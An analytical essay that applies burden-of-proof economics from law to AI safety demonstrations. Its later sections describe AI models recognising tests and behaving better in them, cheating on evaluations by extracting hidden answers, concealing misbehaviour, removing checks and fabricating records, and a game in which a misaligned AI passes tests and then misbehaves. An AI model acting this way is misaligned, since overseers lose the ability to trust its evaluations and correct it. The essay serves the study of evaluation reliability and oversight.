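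The contest has the same problem if no pedestrian presents evidence, because the driver then wins with any evidence at all, whether or not she took care. Putting the burden on an adversary helps only if there is an adversary who has something at stake and can find evidence.

An adversary who knows what happened can also raise the gain from complying above the cost gap, which is the most a firm can save in the single-party model. When *b* is 10 in the contest, the careful driver's evidence would cost a careless driver about $7,400 more, but a driver gains almost $11,900 by taking care. The rest of the gain comes from the pedestrian, who spends about $7,400 against a careful driver and $12,500 against a careless one. Because his spending depends directly on how she drove, the court no longer relies only on her evidence. When he doesn't know how she drove, her gain falls to about $6,000, which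 is within the limit.

The two results therefore apply to different kinds of hearing. An agency that hears only from the regulated party has to make that party prove its case, while a court that hears from two well-informed opponents can often do better by placing the burden of proof on the accuser.

### How the finding fits existing law

Sanchirico supports his finding with the rules of negligence and contract. A plaintiff who says that the defendant was negligent has to prove it. If the defendant answers that the plaintiff was careless too (contributory negligence), the defendant typically has to prove that. In a contract case, a buyer who says that the seller never delivered has to prove it. A seller who replies that the buyer had already broken the contract by not paying a deposit has to prove that the deposit wasn't paid. In all four disputes, the burden falls on the adversary of the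 party whose conduct is in question.

This pattern is what Sanchirico's theory predicts, but a much simpler rule predicts it too, which is that whoever makes an allegation has to prove it. In a lawsuit, people usually make allegations about the other side's conduct, so the two explanations nearly always agree. To separate them, one needs cases in which a party raises the issue of its own conduct:

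| Issue | Incentive target | Who raises it | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's negligence | Defendant | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| Plaintiff's contributory negligence | Plaintiff | Defendant | Defendant |
| Seller's failure to deliver | Seller | Buyer | Buyer |
| Buyer's failure to pay a deposit | Buyer | Seller | Seller |
| Self-defence in a criminal trial | Defendant | Defendant | Defendant may have to produce evidence, prosecution has to persuade |
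| Whether a new drug works | Drug company | Drug company | Drug company |

Self-defence supports both explanations. The defendant raises the issue and may have to produce some evidence, as the simple rule predicts, but her opponent has the harder task of persuading the court, as Sanchirico's theory predicts. Drug approval fits the simple rule, but it contradicts Sanchirico's theory if one applies that theory directly.

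The FDA makes companies prove that their drugs work because the people a bad drug would harm can't argue against it at a hearing. They haven't taken it yet and don't know who they are. If the FDA had to prove that a drug did not work, it would have to run its own trials of every proposed drug, and a company with an untested drug would win approval whenever the agency ran out of money. Approving drugs by default could also do harm that no later payment would undo. Regulators approving AI systems would face the same difficulty if developers held most of the evidence.

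Courts sometimes move the burden in ordinary lawsuits too. *Causality and Association* (2007), a comparison of statistical and legal approaches to cause, describes several relevant cases. In *Ybarra v Spangard*, an American case about a patient injured while unconscious during surgery, the court required the surgical team to explain what had happened. In *Wilsher*, an English case about a baby's injury, however, the defendant did not have to prove that something other than the allegedly negligent treatment, such as low birth weight, was the cause. Australian legislation makes the plaintiff prove causation, but in *Shorey v PT Ltd* the court held that the defendant must still produce evidence to rebut the inferences that the plaintiff's evidence supports.

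*Ybarra* fits neither the theory nor the simple rule, since the patient made the allegation and the team's conduct was in question. But Sanchirico's result depends on an adversary who can contest the case effectively, and a patient who was under anaesthetic saw nothing and cannot say which member of the team to blame. The court's decision is easier to understand if it thought this patient would be a poor adversary.

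### What silence suggests

*Preponderance of Evidence* connects the burden of proof to the ordinary civil standard, under which a court decides for the side whose account is more likely than not to be true. The paper studies negligence when evidence about the injurer's behaviour is imperfect and only the parties have it. It finds that the civil standard, together with the ordinary rules on which evidence a court may hear, gives people the strongest possible incentive to take care, even though the parties have unequal access to evidence and may distort it. If litigation costs nothing, the best assignment of the burden follows from the same principle as the standard.

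A hypothetical example shows how the burden of proof can follow from the standard of proof. Suppose nobody can fake evidence. Half of the pedestrians hit by a careless driver can prove that the driver was careless, and some careful drivers can prove that they were careful. In all other cases the court sees no evidence, so the burden of proof determines who wins.

| Careful drivers who can prove it | Cases without evidence if the driver was careful | Cases without evidence if she was careless | How much care lowers the chance of liability, with the burden on the driver | The same, with the burden on the pedestrian |
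|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 60 points | 50 points |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 30 points | 50 points |

In the first row, a case without evidence is more likely to involve a careless driver, so holding silent drivers liable gives them a stronger incentive to drive carefully. In the second row, silence is more common after careful driving, so the pedestrian should bear the burden. Many careful drivers have no proof of their care, which is a reason to leave the burden on plaintiffs in ordinary accident cases. A surgical team can nearly always say what it did, so its silence suggests that something went wrong.

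By this reasoning, the incentive target should bear the burden whenever good conduct normally leaves proof and bad conduct doesn't. Sanchirico's finding implies that her adversary should bear it in every contest. They differ partly because Sanchirico counts what the parties spend in reaction to each other, while the hypothetical example includes no spending. Hay and Spier count spending but take the conduct as given. They would usually give the burden to the party with the lower expected cost of proof, which depends on how expensive its evidence is and how often its account is true.

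### The burden as a filter on lawsuits

More than a decade earlier, Sanchirico (1996) had given a different reason for putting the burden on plaintiffs. In *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, he asks why doubt at the end of a trial should hurt one side more than the other, and argues that theories of how to decide under uncertainty can't answer this.

The most common explanation is that the burden breaks ties. If the court thinks it exactly as likely as not that the defendant was negligent, the defendant wins. Sanchirico objects that the court's estimate will almost never be exactly 50 percent, so the rule would almost never matter. A rule that the court must be more than, say, 60 percent sure before it rules for the plaintiff would matter, but it is justified only if there is a reason to regard wrongly paying a plaintiff as worse than wrongly refusing one. Sanchirico cites Posner's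 remark that in civil cases there seems to be no such reason.

Cooter and Ulen make a third suggestion, that the court should start out biased towards the defendant. Sanchirico shows that a consistent bias has the same effect as a higher threshold. A court that starts out believing negligence is half as likely as care, and then requires a probability of negligence above 50 percent, needs evidence more than twice as favourable to the plaintiff as to the defendant. A court that starts out neutral and requires a probability above two-thirds needs the same. Sanchirico also finds that Cohen's proposal to use statistical confidence intervals amounts at best to a higher threshold.

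His own explanation begins with the fact that a plaintiff can start an expensive process without paying for all of it. He imagines a $100,000 hearing that establishes with certainty that the defendant owes the plaintiff $1. Everyone would have been better off without it. The state could charge the plaintiff the hearing's full cost, but then she would not receive what the law says she should. It could refuse to hear cases that aren't worth the expense, but it doesn't know which those are until it has heard them, while the plaintiff usually has a better idea beforehand.

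The court can use a plaintiff's knowledge of her case by announcing that she will recover little or nothing if the case turns out not to have been worth hearing. If that amount is less than the cost of suing, she will sue only if she expects the court to find her case worth hearing.

Sanchirico decides which cases are worth hearing by measuring the court's error, which is the difference between what it awards and the legally correct award given all the facts. Awarding $10,000 too much counts the same as awarding $10,000 too little. Without a hearing the plaintiff gets nothing, so the error is the full amount she should have received. After a hearing, the court minimises its average error by awarding the median, meaning the correct award is as likely to be higher as lower. The hearing is worthwhile if it reduces the average error by more than it costs.

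Suppose that a hearing costs $30,000, and that two different cases leave the court with different degrees of doubt about the proper award:

| What the court believes after the hearing | Best award | Average error without a hearing | Average error after it | Reduction | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from $40,000 to $60,000, evenly spread | $50,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | Yes |
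| Anywhere from $0 to $100,000, evenly spread | $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | No |

The court's best estimate is $50,000 in both cases, but it should award $50,000 in the first and nothing in the second. As with the burden of proof, a plaintiff who leaves the court too uncertain gets nothing, and one who passes the threshold gets the full estimate, however far she passes it. The rule works against the plaintiff because she decides whether there will be a hearing, not because of any preference for defendants.

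The court has to commit to this rule in advance. By the time it hears the second plaintiff, the $30,000 is gone, and awarding her $50,000 would be more accurate than awarding her nothing. If plaintiffs expect the court to give in, cases like hers will keep coming.

The right threshold depends on the cost of a hearing and the amount at stake. If hearings cost only $20,000, the second case would be worth hearing too. If the proper award could be anywhere up to $1 million instead of $100,000, the hearing would reduce the average error by $250,000, and the plaintiff should win despite the court's doubt. Sanchirico admits that courts appear to require roughly the same degree of certainty in small cases and large ones.

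The 1996 model takes the law as given and measures courts by how accurately they apply it, so it omits the effect on conduct, which comes first in the 2008 article. The two aims can conflict. Suppose a manufacturer's unsafe design causes many injuries of the second kind, each worth about $50,000 but hard to prove. The filter would keep all of these victims out of court, and the manufacturer would have no reason to change the design. The prospect of hearings could prevent the injuries, even though each hearing would cost $30,000 and reduce the error by only $25,000.

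The filter still explains drug approval better than the 2008 finding does. The company starts a costly review and knows more than the agency about its drug's quality, so making the company prove its case discourages it from submitting a drug it expects to fail. The filter fits contributory negligence less well, because the defendant raises that defence after the plaintiff has started the lawsuit. Bearing the burden of proof could still discourage the defendant from adding a weak defence that would prolong the trial.

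### Dividing the burden between the parties

A court can divide the burden of proof between the two sides. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) models two rivals who report to a decision maker and pay a cost for misreporting. When their reports conflict, the decision maker knows that at least one rival is misreporting, and she allocates the burden according to what she knows about each. If the two are alike in every relevant way, she divides it equally by following whichever report is more extreme. When each further exaggeration costs more than the last, the rivals are more likely to tell large lies than small ones.

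Equal treatment suits a decision-maker who wants to choose well between two rivals based on what they tell her. In a dispute between a driver and a pedestrian, the court instead aims to influence how the driver behaves. It gives the strongest incentive to drive carefully by favouring the driver, even though a careful driver's evidence costs the same as the pedestrian's.

*The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) studies a decision maker who can look for proof herself. This decision maker, the principal, has to divide a sum of money with an agent, and only the agent knows its size. The agent decides how much of it to reveal, and either of them can then make a costly effort to prove the true amount. The principal commits in advance to how much effort she will make and to how they will divide the money, depending on who provides the proof.

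A tax office and a trader are in roughly the same position as the principal and agent in Kattwinkel and Preusser's model. The agent can't be made to pay more than he has revealed, so if the trader has earned $100,000 and reveals $20,000, the office can take at most $20,000. A large fine for failing to prove his income is therefore no threat to a trader who reveals very little. The principal also has her own funds, so she can reward the agent as well as penalise him.

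With these tools, she can induce the agent to reveal the money and share the burden of proving how much there is. Kattwinkel and Preusser find that the best arrangements use up the principal's tools in a particular order. The sum already exists when the agent decides what to reveal, so their result concerns honest reporting and the cost of proof, not how the trader ran his business beforehand. It extends the single-party model because a regulator who can investigate need not choose between demanding all the proof from the firm and finding it all herself. When the firm has little money within her reach, a reward for proof may work where a fine would not.

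## What a safety demonstration costs the developer of an unsafe AI system

Most of what outsiders know about the safety of an AI system comes from the company that built it, which profits if they think the system is safe. In Sanchirico's terms, the primary activity is building the system, including how much the developer spends on training it to behave well and on finding and fixing faults. The evidence is a safety demonstration, which is any test result, report or argument the developer offers to show that the system is safe. A hearing takes place whenever somebody acts on that evidence, such as when a government rules on a release or a hospital picks a supplier. Permission to release the system, or the public's trust in it, takes the place of the fine.

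Sanchirico wrote about courts and agencies, so applying his model to AI extends it. In the AI case, the cost gap is how much more it costs a developer to produce a given demonstration if its system is unsafe than if it is safe.

### A demonstration that shows nothing

Suppose safety work costs a developer $50 million and releasing the system is worth $500 million. To get permission for the release, the developer must present a set of good test results, which costs $2 million if the system is safe. An unsafe system fails some of the tests, so its developer spends another $1 million repeating them and choosing which results to show.

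| | Developer does the safety work | Developer skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | $50 million | $0 |
| Demonstration | $2 million | $3 million |
| Value of release | $500 million | $500 million |
| What the developer keeps | $448 million | $497 million |

Skipping the safety work leaves the developer $49 million better off. A release worth $5 billion wouldn't change that, since the developer would earn the same amount either way. The risk of exposure would reduce the advantage, but perhaps not eliminate it. If investigators uncovered one staged demonstration in fifty, and the developer then lost $1 billion, staging would cost another $20 million on average.

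An official also learns nothing from the demonstration. Suppose six developers in ten do the safety work out of conscience and the other four skip it. All ten present the same results, so the chance that a given system is safe is 60 percent both before and after the official reads them.

A harder demonstration might cost $10 million for a safe system and $70 million for an unsafe one. A developer that does the safety work then keeps $440 million, and one that skips it keeps $430 million, so the work is profitable. But safety work doesn't guarantee a safe system, and a developer that skips it may get one anyway. Suppose the $50 million of work raises the chance of a safe system from 50 to 90 percent, and the developer learns whether its system is safe before preparing the demonstration. The demonstration then costs $16 million on average with the safety work and $40 million without it. The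 developer skips the work, because it would spend $50 million to save $24 million. The work changes the outcome in only four cases out of ten, so the gap between the two demonstration costs would have to be at least $125 million for the work to pay for itself.

Even that gap would be too small for an official deciding about a finished system, because faking the demonstration would then have to cost more than the $500 million that releasing the system is worth.

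### Ranking demonstrations by cost gap

Nobody has measured what it costs to fake these demonstrations. The order below is based on reasoning about what the developer of an unsafe system would have to do to match a safe one, and better evidence could change that order.

| Demonstration | What the developer of an unsafe system has to do | Likely cost gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demos the developer chooses | Try repeatedly and show the good sessions | Close to zero |
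| Scores on public benchmarks | Train for the benchmark, or test several versions and publish the best score | Small |
| In-house evaluations | Choose favourable conditions and keep its own staff quiet | Small to moderate |
| Tests the developer has not seen | Produce a system that behaves well in tests of many kinds | Moderate, but close to zero if the system recognises tests |
| Records made during training | Forge logs that agree with one another, or avoid recording faults | Large if the records are detailed |
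| Conduct in real use | Make the system behave well in use | Largest, because this comes close to making it safe |

When a developer can choose which sessions to show, a demonstration may cost little more with an unsafe system than with a safe one. Suppose the unsafe system does something harmful in one session out of five, each session costs $100, and the developer wants to show twenty clean ones. This costs $2,000 with a safe system and about $2,500 with the unsafe one, because it takes about twenty-five sessions to get twenty clean ones. Even if the audience insisted on twenty clean sessions in a row, the developer could keep going until it got them. That would take about 430 sessions on average and cost $43,000, which is trivial next to $50 million of safety work.

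### Public scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which anybody can score a system. A developer can choose which score to publish, even though publishing a score looks stricter than showing a demo. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates AI models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The ratings measure what users like rather than safety, but a developer could select safety scores in the same way.

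"The Leaderboard Illusion" analysed two million comparisons from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

To measure how much selection can raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The identical copies had margins of error of about plus or minus 20 points, so chance alone could easily produce the 17-point gap between them. If those margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points above the average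 by luck, and the best of 27 about 20 points.

The gain is larger when the versions differ, though its size is unclear. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of the site.

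Developers can also train for a benchmark. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent but brought little improvement on other tasks.

A developer may not need to select or train for the test if the score rises with general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens. They combined each model's results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, then compared how that score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings agree exactly, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

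| Benchmark | What a good score indicates | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round a model's rules | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

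Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. A careless developer wants a capable system anyway, for commercial reasons, so it gets a high score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA without extra safety work. It can't get a good sycophancy score that way, because more capable models did worse. A low correlation with general ability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. The study covered 26 chat models from 2024, such as Llama-3 70B. Current systems are far more capable, so the figures are out of date, although anyone could repeat the method.

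### In-house evaluations and unseen tests

A developer that runs its own evaluation also chooses the conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares the same models under different set-ups, meaning the software that feeds a model its tasks. One set-up splits a task into pieces, has the model work on each and combines the results. The rate of safe answers on TruthfulQA was 1 to 38 percentage points lower with this set-up, depending on the model. A developer could report only the set-up that made its system look safest, without altering any answers. The paper argues that no single combined score can justify a decision to release.

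A company that stages an in-house evaluation has to rely on the silence of employees who know which results it left out. This makes in-house evaluations riskier to fake than benchmark scores, but nobody can say how much riskier.

A developer cannot choose the questions or conditions of a test it has never seen, but the outside evaluator still has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

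METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
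|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities.

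A developer trying to show that its system lacks a dangerous ability wants a low estimate of that ability. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest estimate, so a model that cheats on a task it could have solved would make the system look safer.

### Records and real use

A developer accumulates records while it trains and tests a system, including logs of what the training rewarded, notes on faults and internal incident reports. An honest developer has these records anyway, while a dishonest one must make the logs, emails and staff recollections agree.

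Records are weaker evidence when a developer has trained its system to look good in them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for warning signs. If a developer punished a model in training for suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it. The records would then be authentic and show nothing suspicious, even if the system were unsafe. METR therefore counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company refrained from training against this reasoning. It adds that a conventional evaluation before release cannot check whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that check requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

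Behavior in real use is the hardest evidence to fake, for the same reason that measuring emissions on the road exposed Volkswagen. A system that always behaves well in use is safe in every way its users care about. But this evidence is available only after release, and it reveals little about rare harm. If a system shows no fault in 10,000 conversations, its true fault rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At a million conversations a day, that could mean up to about 300 faults daily.

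### Whether models recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a test, but an AI model can acquire that ability from ordinary training without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and work sessions. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

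These figures show what a model can do when someone asks it directly. Evaluators also want to know whether it thinks about testing unprompted, so they search its written reasoning for remarks on the subject. That method can mislead. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

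| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned testing without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the newer version recognised tests less often.

Examining a model's internal activity hasn't solved the problem either. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign gave them a record of the model's judgement. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

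This weakens a check that some developers use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model called Beam mentions testing during safety tests and in real traffic. Except in tests that try to talk Beam out of its rules, the rates were similar, which the report takes as a sign that the tests are realistic. They may be, but the rates could also be similar if Beam recognized the tests without saying so.

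### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test weakens the evidence only if it changes how the model behaves. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment about this, published in September 2025. Donnelly and colleagues report that inserting or deleting remarks about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Because the researchers made these edits themselves, the change can't be explained by a mere correlation between mentioning tests and behaving better.

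Other experiments disagree about the size of the effect, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that such remarks had little effect on the answers of models that anyone can download, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that the remarks made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.

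In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may be more common when the danger is obvious, which would produce the same difference. *SayDo* reported no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode the model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous pouring task.

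*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post, reports on a task built to tempt models into cheating. When one added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent of attempts, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. According to peralice, who has since become less sure how to interpret the result, the work was a couple of days' research and is very tentative. If the result holds, a safety test that looks like a test would have understated the newer model's cheating by a factor of almost five, and the older model's only slightly.

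In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real use. The test measured whether a model working on a long task respects a warning it comes across. All six did worse in the test than in real use, which is the best evidence against the simple view that models behave better when tested.

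Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that models succeeded 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. They mentioned testing in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, versus 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. Models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for those that thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions and so had reason to ignore the warning.

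Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or an incorrect purpose of the test moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The tests were matched to real cases only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

If a safe system fails because it misreads the test, its developer has to spend money on new tests or explanations, as honest firms without records do, so true evidence becomes more expensive. If an unsafe system correctly guesses the test's purpose and behaves accordingly, false evidence becomes cheaper. Both effects narrow the cost gap between true and false evidence, which makes demonstrations less reliable.

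### False reassurance without deceit

In Sanchirico's model, the same party misbehaves and then decides whether to lie about it. An AI developer and its system are separate, however, and the system's behaviour in tests can mislead everyone, including the developer.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats the system itself as the strategic party. In its simple game, an evaluator tests an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with its developers' aims, and then decides whether to deploy it. Both sides get 0 if the evaluator doesn't deploy the AI. After deployment, the AI gets 1 if it takes the action it prefers, and the evaluator gets 1 or −1 depending on what the AI does.

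Suppose there is one test and one later occasion to act, and the evaluator deploys any AI that passes. An AI that can recognise the test behaves well in it and misbehaves afterwards, for a payoff of 1 to the AI and −1 to the evaluator. An AI that can't tell the test from the later occasion must misbehave with the same probability *q* in both, so its chance of passing the test and then misbehaving is (1 − *q*) × *q*, which is at most one in four. Recognising the test therefore makes successful deception at least four times as likely, and an AI that can do so gives up nothing by behaving well in the test.

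An AI system can seem safer in tests than it is in use even if it has no plans of its own. It may have learned that certain prompts call for cautious answers, and those prompts may be more common in tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, although their reasoning contained no mention of testing. Real training text also includes descriptions of safety tests, so a developer could raise its models' scores in the same way by accident.

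Suppose officials think that 80 percent of systems are safe, that a safe system passes a certain test 95 percent of the time, and that an unsafe one passes 40 percent of the time. A pass should raise their estimate that the system is safe to about 90 percent. If unsafe systems have come to behave well in tests and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass should raise it only to about 81 percent. Officials who don't know about the change will still estimate 90 percent, and so will an honest developer.

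The developer in this example pays nothing extra for the false evidence, so Sanchirico's mechanism has no effect. Penalties for tampering don't help much, because nobody has tampered. They may even target the wrong choice, since the developer is deciding how hard to look for faults. Suppose a more realistic test costs $5 million and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a fault that would cost $100 million in repairs and delay. Running the test would cost the developer $25 million on average, including repairs and delay. If the same fault went unnoticed, it would cost the developer $40 million and the public far more. Skipping the test would therefore cost the developer only $8 million on average, which gives it a financial reason not to look.

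### Few developers and unknown costs

Sanchirico hopes that firms will report the costs of evidence honestly. This is least likely in an industry with few firms, and only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. All of them would gain if the government chose demonstrations that were easy to stage.

The companies may not know the costs themselves, and a company whose system recognises tests may not know that its demonstration is false. Findings about one model also transfer poorly to others. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they revealed one model's ability to recognise tests could do little better than chance with another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models from seven families, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness the researchers measured.

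Costs also change with each generation of models. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. A regulator that fixed its demands in advance, as Sanchirico's model requires, could find that lying no longer cost more than telling the truth by the next release.

When public trust is at stake, nobody sets a schedule. Customers and journalists don't announce beforehand which demonstration would convince them, so the developer chooses what evidence to present and when.

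Even an outside evaluator may depend on the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

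### Demonstrations that revealed faults

Some safety demonstrations embarrass the developer, so not all of them are costless. METR, relying partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared with it, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI also uses AI agents with large computing budgets to search its models for faults. According to Infobae, the faults they found include using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that were in the way and fabricating records without telling the user.

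Anthropic has also published unfavourable evidence, describing misbehaviour that its own audits uncovered. It chose its main cases from records in which the model didn't mention a test, but it warns that this precaution falls well short of proving that the model would behave the same way in real use. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude Haiku 4.5 model, in which the company declined to give full results for a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so the company didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations.

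These cases show that some tests still catch some faults, and that some developers look for faults and report them. A reported fault is easier to believe than a clean result, because a developer seldom gains by inventing a fault. But the reports don't show how many faults developers missed or kept to themselves. The incentive to keep quiet also grows with what a developer would lose by reporting a fault, which could be some good publicity or a $500 million release.

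METR thinks OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI detected it. If future models show far fewer faults, METR says it could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. A clean record alone would not show whether a system is safer or better at hiding its faults.

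## Making a staged safety demonstration more expensive

In the hypothetical example of a release worth $500 million, a developer that skipped $50 million of safety work came out $49 million ahead, because faking the demonstration cost only $1 million more than giving an honest one. A remedy has to raise that difference to at least $50 million while keeping honest proof affordable. Nobody has measured how the available remedies affect the cost of faking or of honest proof, so the table gives rough judgements.

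| Remedy | What it adds to the cost of faking | What it adds to the cost of honest proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tests held back from the developer | A lot, unless the system recognises tests | Little, apart from delay |
| Evaluators working inside the company | A lot, if they can publish what they learn | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets |
| Records that nobody can alter later | A lot for later forgery, nothing for work that nobody logged | Almost nothing |
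| Incident reports | Some, if outsiders can discover what the developer hides | Embarrassment, which discourages looking for faults |
| Penalties for false statements | The fine times the chance of paying it | A small risk of a mistaken fine |
| Outside auditors | Whatever a false report costs the auditor | The auditor's fee |

### Tests the developer has not seen

A developer can train its system to behave well in the situations it expects a test to contain. Suppose this training covers 90 percent of the situations that matter, and the system fails in all the others. If an outsider picks the test situations at random, the system has a 59 percent chance of passing all of them when there are five, 12 percent when there are twenty, and about 0.5 percent when there are fifty. To have an even chance of passing fifty, the developer would have to cover 98.6 percent of situations, which is close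 to making the system safe.

A safe system that fails once in a thousand situations would pass the fifty-situation test 95 percent of the time, and running fifty situations costs little more than running five. Lengthening a hidden test therefore makes faking much harder and costs honest developers almost nothing.

A test makes a safety demonstration harder to stage only if the evaluator limits the number of attempts. A developer with a 0.5 percent chance of passing each attempt needs about 200 attempts on average, which is manageable if each one takes an afternoon. The questions also have to stay hidden. If the system runs on the developer's own servers, its staff can read the questions in the logs, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next system. Even with new questions, a system that recognises tests can behave well in situations that nobody prepared it for.

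The European Commission has been able to run such tests since August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

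For honest developers, the main cost of outside evaluation may be delay. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes an unnamed employee of an AI company who called outside evaluators very slow and said the company was far better at drawing out a model's abilities. If a release earned $500 million evenly over a year, a two-week delay would cost about $19 million. Delay costs careful and careless developers the same, so it doesn't widen the gap between their costs.

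### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who can read internal documents and talk to employees is harder to fool than one who sees only the finished system. To deceive her, a careless developer has to make its logs and emails agree with its claims and keep its staff quiet. If twenty employees know about a staged demonstration and each has an independent 3 percent chance of telling her in a private interview, the chance that at least one does is about 46 percent. If exposure cost the developer its $500 million release, the interviews alone would add about $228 million to the expected cost of faking. For an honest developer, they would take only an hour or two of each employee's time.

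Outside evaluators had far less access a few years ago. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, done under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic supplied all of this evidence, which is a weakness if a developer wants to mislead the reviewer.

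Even so, such a review can go against the developer. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

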